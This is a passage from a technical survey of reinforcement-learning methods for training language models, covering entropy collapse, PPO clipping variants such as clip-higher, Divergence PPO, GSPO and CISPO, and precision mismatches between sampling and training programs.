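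Even rewarding a rare token raises entropy only temporarily. As the rare token's probability in the example climbs from 10% to 50%, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. If the token keeps being rewarded and reaches 99%, entropy falls to 0.06. Any policy that learns to put nearly all its probability on a single answer ends up with low entropy, whichever answer it favoured at first.

The covariance is only the first-order effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives a further term through which the variance of the advantages also lowers entropy. For example, when two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the covariance is zero, but an update that favours either token makes the probabilities less even. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a related explanation for long runs, in which accumulating variance gradually degrades the target distribution.

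### Is entropy the price of performance?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to each run, relating validation accuracy R to entropy:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data, and these two constants were enough to fit more than 200 data points. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a. On this curve, a policy whose entropy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 has already made 84% of the available improvement, so further training can add little accuracy. A June 2025 summary of the paper under the same title reports that constants estimated from the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

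Entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training, so one can predict the other without causing it. The curve relating them therefore does not prove that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Testing this requires changing the entropy and measuring the effect on accuracy.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its level before training. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of an ordinary GRPO run, which had improved quickly and then levelled off as its entropy collapsed.

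They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. Only LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, had the strongly negative correlation that Cui's curve would suggest, at −0.89. The correlations for the five mathematics benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to +0.42, and the correlation for a test of following instructions was +0.63. The fit therefore seems to describe runs in which nothing controls entropy, as Cui and colleagues present it, but its ceiling isn't a limit on what the model can learn. Their own remedies, which keep entropy higher, also improved the final scores.

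### How clipping holds back unlikely tokens

PPO's clipping rule also contributes to the fall in entropy. With ε = 0.2, a good token that has a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never affects it. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified this asymmetry when entropy collapsed in a first GRPO run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

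Their remedy, called clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The token at 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128. This gain is small, but it compounds over successive batches. If the token rose exactly to the limit each time, it would take 22 batches to get from 1% to 50% with the old limit and 16 with the new one. Yu and colleagues kept the lower limit because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens towards zero.

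The change raised entropy and made the samples more varied. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. DAPO combines it with several other changes, added one after another in this table of AIME 2024 scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
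| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Clip-higher added two points. Each score averages 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. The gain from each change may also depend on the changes made before it.

The largest improvement came from dynamic sampling, which discards every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, since these provide no signal, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results. Yu and colleagues had found that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept growing, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. The extra sampling didn't make training slower overall, because the model needed fewer steps. However, dynamic sampling can't help with a problem the policy never solves, because it discards that problem every time.

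### Opposite effects of the two limits

To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, Park and colleagues first analysed random rewards, which carry no information about the answers. They proved that, compared with an unclipped update, clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it.

A token's probability can rise past the upper limit of 20% only if it started below 83%. When one token dominates, the tokens that cross either the upper or lower limit are nearly all rare. The upper limit stops training from making these tokens more common, and the lower limit stops it from making them rarer.

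To simplify the problem, the proof treats the logits in each state as independent, considers small updates, and analyses clipping after a single step on one sampled token. It also assumes a "heavy head", meaning that one token already has nearly all the probability. This is true of pretrained models in most positions but not of a network with random weights. When Park and colleagues trained such a network on random rewards, its entropy stayed roughly constant.

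They then checked the result under more realistic conditions, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, real rewards and the AdamW optimiser. They copied the model and optimiser after one update and varied only the clipping in the next. Turning on the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and turning on the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. With equal limits, clipping therefore reduced entropy overall.

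Longer runs with a 7-billion-parameter model tested whether this matters for mathematics. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and three training runs, with standard deviations. Coverage is the share of problems the model answers correctly at least once in 32 attempts.

| Clipping | Coverage | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at ε = 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
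| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Removing the upper limit let the model solve more problems at least once but hardly changed its average accuracy. Entropy still fell in the runs with real rewards and no upper limit, so clipping can't be the only cause of collapse.

Jin and colleagues got matching results. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 increased entropy. Loosening the lower limit to 0.72 worsened the collapse, and tightening it to 0.88 reduced the collapse. Removing both limits did no harm when they made few updates per batch. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster with the standard limits and rise faster with the raised upper limit. The extra updates also improved the training reward much more than the test scores.

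### Entropy bonuses and runaway entropy

The oldest remedy is PPO's entropy bonus, but it's hard to find a strength that works in language models. Cui and colleagues found simple entropy regularisation ineffective, and the earlier PPO-max experiments showed how sensitive training can be to the limit on the bonus.

A large vocabulary is probably part of the difficulty, because entropy does not measure whether the alternatives make sense. A policy that splits its probability equally between two sensible next tokens has an entropy of 0.69. A policy that gives one token 95% and spreads the other 5% evenly over 50,000 irrelevant tokens has an entropy of 0.74, so it receives a larger entropy bonus. If it did this at every position, fewer than 1% of its 100-token responses would be free of irrelevant tokens.

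Once text starts to become incoherent, the next tokens are harder to predict, which can raise entropy further. Yu and colleagues associate excessive entropy with gibberish and repetition. They also saw entropy and length grow excessively when the loss gave every response equal weight, because each token in a long, rambling response received only a small penalty. Giving every token equal weight stopped this growth, although it added only one point to the AIME score.

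An adaptive target is meant to avoid both failures. Jin and colleagues used a version in which the bonus applies only while entropy is below a threshold δ. Its coefficient rises by a fixed amount after each step below δ and falls by the same amount after each step above it. They set δ to the model's average entropy on 1,000 training prompts, measured before reinforcement learning. Entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the threshold. This is good evidence that a bonus can work when its coefficient is adjusted during training, though it comes from one model trained on mathematics.

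*Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long research tasks, describes a method that intervenes only after collapse. When a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward, the method returns to the last checkpoint before the fall and resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The paper argues against using a strong bonus from the start, because it can disrupt training before a collapse even though it helps afterwards.

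*Reasoning with Exploration* adds a limited entropy term to each token's advantage, which gives more weight to tokens chosen when the model is uncertain. It does not differentiate that term, so training never raises entropy for its own sake.

### Restraining the tokens that cause the fall

If a few tokens cause most of the fall in entropy, it makes sense to restrain only those. Cui and colleagues give each sampled token a score:

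score = (log π(yₜ) − its batch mean) · (Aₜ − its batch mean)

The score is high for a likely token with a high advantage and for an unlikely token with a low advantage, and both cases lower entropy. Clip-Cov removes the gradients of a small random selection of high-scoring tokens. KL-Cov keeps the gradients but adds a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest scores.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation that Cui and colleagues wrote for a public training library, compares both methods with GRPO and clip-higher. The averages cover seven mathematics benchmarks.

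| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

On this evidence, targeting the tokens works better than raising the upper limit. Clip-higher greatly improved the larger model's score on the difficult AIME problems but lowered it on the easier MATH-500. Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. But the table gives no error bars, and the people who invented two of the methods ran the comparison. The gains at 7 billion parameters are small enough that a different random seed might change the methods' ranking.

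*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* offers some independent support for the general idea. Its method, SCOPE, scores tokens by a different rule and applies a KL penalty to about the top 5%. This improved mathematical reasoning in models of several sizes and designs.

Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse, so they propose a broader rule that adjusts the weight of all such tokens in the loss. Their method controlled entropy while keeping accuracy competitive.

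### One practitioner's five attempts

Verma tried several of these remedies in turn while training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The responses in each group became similar and learning stalled, but the run did not crash and the reward could still look acceptable.

The second and third versions added an entropy bonus. A small bonus did not prevent entropy from collapsing, while a large one made it rise uncontrollably and the output became incoherent. Verma attributes this to the bonus staying fixed while the pressure towards collapse changes during a run, so a strength that works at step 50 may be wrong by step 200.

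The fourth version replaced the bonus with clip-higher, which delayed the collapse in entropy but did not prevent it. Verma warns that a short test can make a delay like this look like a solution.

The fifth version combined clip-higher with Clip-Cov, which removed the gradients of at most two tokens in every 10,000. Entropy oscillated less and less, reaching about 0.73, and then drifted slowly towards 0.64 by step 750. Verma first recorded 0.73 as an equilibrium but corrected this after the later measurements.

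The sequence of failures is informative because published papers seldom describe such runs, but the accuracy figures are less reliable. Between steps 500 and 750, the fifth version gained 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another. Verma was choosing checkpoints with tests of about 36 questions, so these gains amount to only two or three answers. On 500 questions per set, the step-750 scores were 7 to 11 points lower than on the small tests. The fifth version was still the best of the five, but two later evaluations put its overall accuracy at 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma had not determined which was correct.

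Other runs in the same account suggest that Clip-Cov is less decisive. One run kept its entropy without Clip-Cov, although its accuracy fluctuated. Another run used Clip-Cov, but its responses were still too short by the end.

### When low entropy does no harm

A model that has learned how to solve a problem should concentrate its probability on fewer next steps, so a fall in entropy is partly a result of successful training. Three quarters of the improvement that Cui and colleagues measured accompanied the early drop in entropy. *Long-MDR* counts a fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. In some of Verma's runs with larger models, low entropy went with better results.

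Jin and colleagues found that smaller training sets led to lower entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. In their coding results, accuracy was higher when entropy was lower.

Low entropy does not necessarily mean that the model has lost an ability. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* finds that entropy collapse mainly reduced how often a model produced a correct solution, rather than the range of problems it could solve. Its measure of diversity stayed above 0.84 throughout. The difference may not matter much for further training, though. If a model produces a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses will miss it about 98% of the time.

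Whether low entropy is harmful also depends on how people use the model. Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with 15 combinations of clipping limits. Higher entropy was correlated with better coverage over 32 attempts but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. A fall in entropy therefore reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and checking them with a verifier, but it may not hurt someone who wants only one answer per question.

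Collapse can also make a model's confidence less useful. Before training, Jin's model gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, so the probabilities became less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding low entropy made this problem worse, and rewarding high entropy reduced it.

Nobody has found a level of entropy that suits every task. Yu and colleagues got their best results when entropy rose slowly after the initial fall, whereas it fell slowly in Verma's best run. Verma also cautions against comparing entropy values between tasks, because the normal range differs so much.

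## Why can clipping fail to limit how far the model moves?

PPO's clipping does little to restrain likely tokens, where most of the probability lies. It also holds back unlikely tokens, which is one reason policies stop exploring. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to the probability ratio. PPO calculates this ratio for one sampled token, and it is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed.

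### Why one token's ratio misleads

Suppose training raises a good token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and, elsewhere in the text, lowers a bad token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80.

| | Good token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Bad token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| PPO's gradient with ε = 0.2 | None | Still lowers the probability |

PPO stops pushing the rare token's probability up once it passes 0.00012, but it still pushes the common token's probability down at 0.80, even though that change moves 19 times as much probability.

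The ratio's distance from 1, averaged over every token the old policy might sample, measures the change correctly because it equals twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. But PPO checks only the token that was sampled. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion, the average distance is about 0.02. One draw in 10,000 picks the rare token and gives a distance of 99, while every other draw gives about 0.01.

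Qi and colleagues found that many of the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model were numbers, mathematical symbols or words that organise an argument, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without clipping tokens with a probability below 10%, it learned faster than with clip-higher. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped it up at first, but the reward later fell as entropy collapsed.

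### Divergence PPO

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence PPO, which limits the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. In its simplest form, it removes a token's gradient if the token's probability has already moved by more than δ in the direction the advantage favours. With δ = 0.15, the rare token in the example can rise to about 0.15, and the common token's gradient is removed once its probability reaches 0.84. This amounts to clipping the ratio with a range of δ divided by the token's old probability, so the range is wider for rarer tokens.

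A fuller version compares the old and new probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups all the others into a single token. Both versions can underestimate the true divergence, because changes among the grouped tokens may cancel. The fuller version misses little, since the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run and 99.9% after 100 steps. Training worked about equally well with either version.

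The theory adapts TRPO's guarantee to text. TRPO's bound becomes infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, so Qi and colleagues derived two bounds for responses of at most T tokens:

true improvement ≥ predicted improvement − 2ξT(T − 1) · D_max²

true improvement ≥ predicted improvement − 4ξ · D_sum

Here ξ is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, D_max is the largest total variation at any position, and D_sum is the average total variation summed over a response.

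The predicted improvement can't exceed 2ξT · D_max, so for 1,000-token responses the first bound can guarantee progress only if D_max is below about 0.001. The experiments used a threshold δ of 0.15 or 0.2. The predicted improvement also can't exceed 2ξ · D_sum, which is half the penalty in the second bound, so that bound limits the damage an update can do but never guarantees an improvement. The theory gives a reason to measure total variation, but only experiments support the thresholds used.

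*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps ratio clipping but calculates separate limits for each starting probability. These limits are how far one token's probability could move if the whole distribution had to stay within a fixed divergence. With a KL limit of 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.08 can rise to about 0.25, compared with 0.096 under ordinary clipping. A token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.93 or fall to 0.59. BandPO beat GRPO and clip-higher on mathematics with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

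### Bad tokens with large ratios

PPO does not clip the ratio when a token has a negative advantage and its probability has risen, so that training can push the probability back down. The token contributes its ratio times its advantage to the objective, so an advantage of −1 contributes −1,000 at a ratio of 1,000. This term has no lower bound, and its gradient grows in proportion to the ratio.

A large vocabulary makes very high probability ratios easy to reach. If a token had a probability of 0.0001 when the policy sampled it and other updates have since raised that probability to 0.1, its ratio is 1,000, and it can outweigh hundreds of other tokens in the batch.

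Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that PPO's clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient cancels the gradient where clipping applies and is zero everywhere else, including for bad tokens with large ratios, so the protection is one-sided. On five simulated robot tasks, training with this penalty gave the same curves as clipping, as the proof predicts.

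Dual clipping adds the missing limit. When the advantage is negative, the objective becomes:

max( min( ρA , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) , cA )

The constant c is greater than 1. With c = 3 and an advantage of −1, a token can contribute no less than −3, and its gradient is zero once the ratio exceeds 3. A bad token whose probability has risen far too much therefore gets no correction from that sample. In *BandPO*, Li and colleagues credit the extra bound to Ye and others, and note that a training framework for language models has adopted it.

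### Two programs, one set of weights

Ratios can also be large before training has changed the model. Most systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that, even with identical weights, the two programs could assign very different probabilities to the same token, in some cases about 1 in one program and about 0 in the other.

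The programs disagree because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. Most training uses a 16-bit format called BF16. Between 256 and 512, the only whole numbers it can represent are even. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and the same happens if you add another 1. But adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Hardware usually keeps running totals at higher precision, but it still rounds results between operations. The order can differ because the sampling program works through a response one token at a time, while the training program processes the whole response at once. They may also divide the work differently among processors.

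In a 2026 lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported the largest gaps they had found between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training programs. The gap reached 1.0, the maximum possible, for a 32-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, compared with about 0.4 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school-level ones. The small model's gap also reached about 1.0 when sampling used 8-bit integers. The largest gaps were wider when responses were longer and when the two programs differed more in how they split the work. On easy problems, the mismatch made little difference to training, even for a 32-billion-parameter model.

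The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through the few that score highest. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny rounding error can change the router's choice, and the token then passes through a different expert's weights. Yao and colleagues also point to the specially optimised code these models use.

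The mismatch makes even the first update on a fresh batch off-policy. An equal push on every token cancels out when a policy learns from its own samples, but not when the update is off-policy.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calculates that what remains pulls the training program's policy towards the sampling program's where the average advantage is positive, and pushes the two apart where it is negative. GRPO's group average doesn't prevent this, because it makes the advantages average zero only over a prompt's responses as a whole. The average is still positive partway through a promising solution and negative after a mistake.

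### Making the programs agree

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, propose replacing BF16 with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range. The next number above 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. In the example above, FP16 gives 258 whatever the order of addition.

Switching both programs to FP16 removed nearly all the mismatch. Training became more stable and models learned faster with several algorithms and model families, including a 14-billion-parameter model and a mixture-of-experts model. This benefit probably comes from the closer agreement between the two programs, since FP16 alone did not make the model better at mathematics. Without further training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 20.1% on AIME 2024 in FP16 and 22.6% in BF16, with responses limited to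 8,000 tokens.

FP16's main drawback is its smaller range. The largest number it can hold is about 66,000, and very small gradients round to zero. Training code prevents this rounding by multiplying the loss by a large factor and dividing the gradients by it afterwards, which requires extra coordination between processors. FP16 also doesn't help developers who want to sample with 8-bit numbers to save time. They have a strong reason to want this, because generation took about 70% of the training time in the 32-billion-parameter runs that Yao and colleagues studied.

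For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which experts the sampling program used for each token and makes the training program use the same ones. This removes the sudden jumps but leaves the smaller rounding differences. It also requires storing the routes, and it sometimes trains a token through experts that the training program's own router would not have chosen.

### Weighting or dropping the tokens

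Developers can instead accept the mismatch and correct for it. Let μ_old be the sampling program's policy and π_old the training program's policy, both with the weights that generated the data. The full ratio then has two parts:

π / μ_old = (π / π_old) · (π_old / μ_old)

π / π_old reflects the updates since sampling, and π_old / μ_old reflects the difference between the programs. Yao and colleagues keep PPO's clipped objective for the updates and multiply each token's gradient by a truncated importance weight:

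weight = min( π_old / μ_old , C )

If the training program gives a token half the probability that the sampling program gave it, the token counts half as much. Capping the weights at C keeps a few tokens from dominating the update but introduces some bias. Truncated weights improved training in the 32-billion-parameter setting. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the two programs' probabilities differed less, they did not always help but did no harm. With this correction, the larger model performed as well with 8-bit sampling as with 16-bit sampling.

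To calculate π_old, the training program must process every response once more. In the FP16 paper, Qi and colleagues estimate that this adds about 25% to the compute used for training. They also note that the importance weights correct the gradient for the training program's policy, although people will use the model through the sampling program. Making the two programs agree more closely addresses both problems.

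*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning (2026)* points out that a token's weight corrects the choice of that token but not how often the sampler reached the text before it. Weighting whole responses would correct both, but each weight would be a product of thousands of ratios. If each token's log-ratio has an independent random error of about 0.01, the errors over 10,000 tokens typically change the product by a factor of 2.7. Qi and colleagues describe training with whole-response weights as more stable but slow.

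The simplest correction drops tokens whose ratio is out of range. In its mathematics runs, SAO, Hou and colleagues' method for training agents, ignores every token whose full ratio is below 0.7 or above 6, whatever its advantage. This also deals with bad tokens whose ratios have become very large, and it needs no extra pass to calculate π_old. However, it also removes the correction that PPO applies when a token has moved far in the wrong direction.

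With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while GRPO with this mask remained stable. The masked version scored 93.5 on AIME 2025, compared with 84.2 for ordinary GRPO before it collapsed. On the harder BeyondAIME, the masked version scored 70.8 and ordinary GRPO scored 54.8.

### Which old policy should the limit use?

A limit on how far the model moves must be measured from a starting point, either the sampling program's probabilities or those the training program calculates from the same weights. The experiments on Divergence PPO suggest that the sampling program's probabilities are the better choice. Qi and colleagues repeated the test on solvable problems from the critic experiments described earlier, and trained in BF16 to expose any instability.

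Training without any limit collapsed, despite a very low learning rate. PPO-style clipping also collapsed when it measured change from the probabilities recalculated by the training program. Divergence PPO reached nearly full reward when it measured change from the sampling program's probabilities, but it collapsed when it used the recalculated ones instead.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep an otherwise unlimited run stable. Ignoring tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a very small number of large pushes against likely tokens seems to have caused the collapse. Ordinary clipping with ε = 0.2 would block all of these pushes if it measured from the same starting point, because a fall of 0.5 in probability always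 takes the ratio below 0.8. This collapse is therefore stronger evidence about the choice of starting point than about the use of ratios.

Truncating the weights made training collapse sooner in these tests, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' results. But the tests capped the full ratio, including changes from training, whereas Yao and colleagues cap only the difference between the programs. Qi and colleagues suspect that their cap weakened the signal from rare tokens.

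Yao and colleagues also reach a different conclusion about the starting point. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on school mathematics, and the only method that worked consistently was to recalculate the probabilities and use truncated weights. Measuring PPO's ratio from the sampling program's probabilities did worse, because clipping could remove tokens before the policy had moved. For example, if the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the training program gives it 0.00013, the ratio is 1.3 before the first update. Divergence PPO would ignore such a small difference in probability, which may be why it can safely measure from the sampling program while ordinary PPO struggles to.

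Li, Zhou and Lan tested the two sources of mismatch separately. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from given ones. One sampler used 8-bit numbers with up-to-date weights, and another used 16-bit numbers but kept its initial weights throughout. The model solved 8.2% of test puzzles before training and 46.5% after training on matching data.

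| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated weights and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centring subtracts the average push that the sampler's probabilities would produce at each position, which removes the leftover described above. It fully compensated for the 8-bit sampler but worked poorly with outdated weights. Li and colleagues explain that the error from using different programs stays roughly constant, while the error from outdated weights compounds because each biased update moves the policy further from the sampler.

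PPO failed with the outdated sampler partly because it measured each ratio from the policy just before the current batch, which left out the earlier movement since the sampler last received new weights. The paper's method measures the change due to training from the sampler's weights, clips that part of the ratio, and updates the sampler when the importance weights become too uneven. It scored 31.7% with the outdated sampler, about the same as truncated weights with centring. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, though, updating the sampler prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. No correction came close to the accuracy of training on fresh data, although these were short runs with small models.

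### GSPO and CISPO

Two widely used alternatives to PPO's clipping change what happens to the ratio. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the whole response:

ρ_response = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the T token ratios, so random errors at individual tokens largely average out. The mean suits rewards that judge a complete response and makes a single badly routed token less disruptive. In the FP16 experiments, GSPO also trained better in FP16 than in BF16, so averaging does not remove the whole problem.

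A large change in one token's probability also barely affects the average. If one token in a 1,000-token response falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and nothing else changes, the response's ratio is 0.9998. If a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 instead, the ratio is 1.0046. GSPO therefore needs a very narrow clipping range, and rare tokens still affect the ratio much more than common ones. When a response crosses the limit, clipping removes the gradient from all its tokens, including those whose probabilities have hardly changed.

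CISPO, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced the same year, keeps a gradient for every token. It weights each token's policy gradient by the ratio, up to a cap:

gradient = min( ρ , C ) · A · ∇ log π

With CISPO's cap set at 5, the rare token whose ratio has reached 100 still gets an upward push with a weight of 5, whereas under PPO it would get none. This helps the model learn from the unusual words at which its reasoning changes course. However, the cap limits only the strength of each push, so repeated pushes can still move the policy a long way. CISPO was one of the methods that collapsed in the test with solvable problems.

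Qi and colleagues also compared CISPO with GRPO and Divergence PPO in five larger settings, using about 13,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. CISPO collapsed suddenly on the 30-billion-parameter base model without routing replay. GRPO with clip-higher collapsed on the version already trained to reason. Divergence PPO was stable in all five settings and learned faster. On the base model, Divergence PPO without routing replay outperformed the other two methods with replay, and adding replay improved its results further.

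Divergence PPO also outperformed GRPO when the reward came from a learned model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it reached a reward of 70.3 after 450 steps, compared with 45.2 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges responses, its length-corrected win rate was 80.9%, compared with 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training. Even with a more accurate limit on each update, the policy still over-optimised its reward model. Versions after step 150 earned more reward but did worse on the test, so the win rates reported here come from that step.

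### Smooth penalties instead of clipping

Clipping and masking both switch a gradient off abruptly, and once a token is too far out, neither pulls it back. Simple policy optimisation, which Xie and colleagues developed for control tasks, replaces the cut-off with a quadratic penalty:

ρA − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (ρ − 1)²

For a good token, this objective is largest when the ratio is 1 + ε, PPO's upper limit. The push to raise the ratio weakens as it approaches that limit and reverses beyond it.

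In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) applied this penalty to language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, making up to 16 passes over each batch. GRPO usually became unstable at about eight passes and had collapsed by 16. The smooth penalty kept training stable for longer and reached similar accuracy, although the reward rose more slowly at first.

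They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 11.3% with the penalty and 7.3% with a clipped method, while the uncorrected rate was slightly lower with the penalty, at 17.1% compared with 18.2%. Scores on general benchmarks dropped by 4 to 5% with the penalty and by 12 to 16% with the clipped method. Slower updates may explain part of this difference, since they change less of what the model had already learned.

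Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, object that this penalty still depends on the ratio. They multiply the penalty by the token's old probability, and the resulting method, DRPO, is a smooth version of Divergence PPO. The next table shows how each method weights the gradient in the opening example, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.15. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a negative weight reverses it.

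| Method | Good token, 0.0001 to 0.01 | Bad token, 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 1 |
| Quadratic penalty on the ratio | −494 | 0.04 |
| Divergence PPO | 1 | 0 |
| DRPO | 0.93 | −0.27 |

The penalty on the ratio pushes a low-probability token very strongly back toward its old probability. Such tokens are common enough to matter, since 7.8% of the tokens sampled from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a probability of 1% or less.

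In six settings, some using 8-bit numbers, DRPO matched or beat the best of the other methods. GRPO and the ratio penalty were often unstable, especially at low precision. That may explain the difference from Çağatan's results, which came from smaller models without a mixture of experts. Training without any limit sometimes worked well, but performance later dropped in three of the six settings.

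The settings of DRPO's penalty are harder to interpret, because Yao and colleagues give its threshold as 12.5 but a probability can't move by more than 1. If 12.5 is really the threshold, every weight would stay between 0.92 and 1.08, and the penalty would never reverse an update. The number may instead be a coefficient, such as the inverse of δ. Several of the DRPO researchers also worked on Divergence PPO, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

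*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning (2026)* accepts the idea of limiting divergence but questions Divergence PPO's use of the same threshold at every position. An early token affects every token after it, and the proof of Divergence PPO's first bound does weight each change in proportion to the number of tokens still to come.

*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL (2026)* objects that the method still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further away. How much this matters depends on which divergence one wants to limit. If the logits could change independently, the ratio would correctly show whether an update increases the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. It can be wrong for the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, because making a token more likely can reduce that divergence even when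 the token's ratio is already slightly above 1.

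## Which small settings decide whether a run is stable, and how is failure noticed?

A run can also fail because of a setting that belongs to no single part of the algorithm, such as the padding token, an optimiser constant or the number of updates per batch. Papers often omit these details, so developers have learned much of what they know about them by trying to reproduce other people's results.

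### Reproducing OpenAI's summariser

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Reddit summariser of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds per size and the same learning rate throughout. Larger models generally wrote better summaries, as in the original work. GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written references nearly 80% of the time.

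"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" describes more than 20 implementation details, but tests only one of the PPO details, reward whitening, by training with and without it. Whitening divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. It led to shorter summaries that won fewer comparisons, but made little difference between summaries of similar length. The paper supports the other PPO details by explaining how the code works.

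A language model stops writing by producing an end-of-text token. Many developers also use this token to pad the texts in a batch to the same length. Supervised training ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end-of-text tokens, and the model may never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore used a separate padding token.

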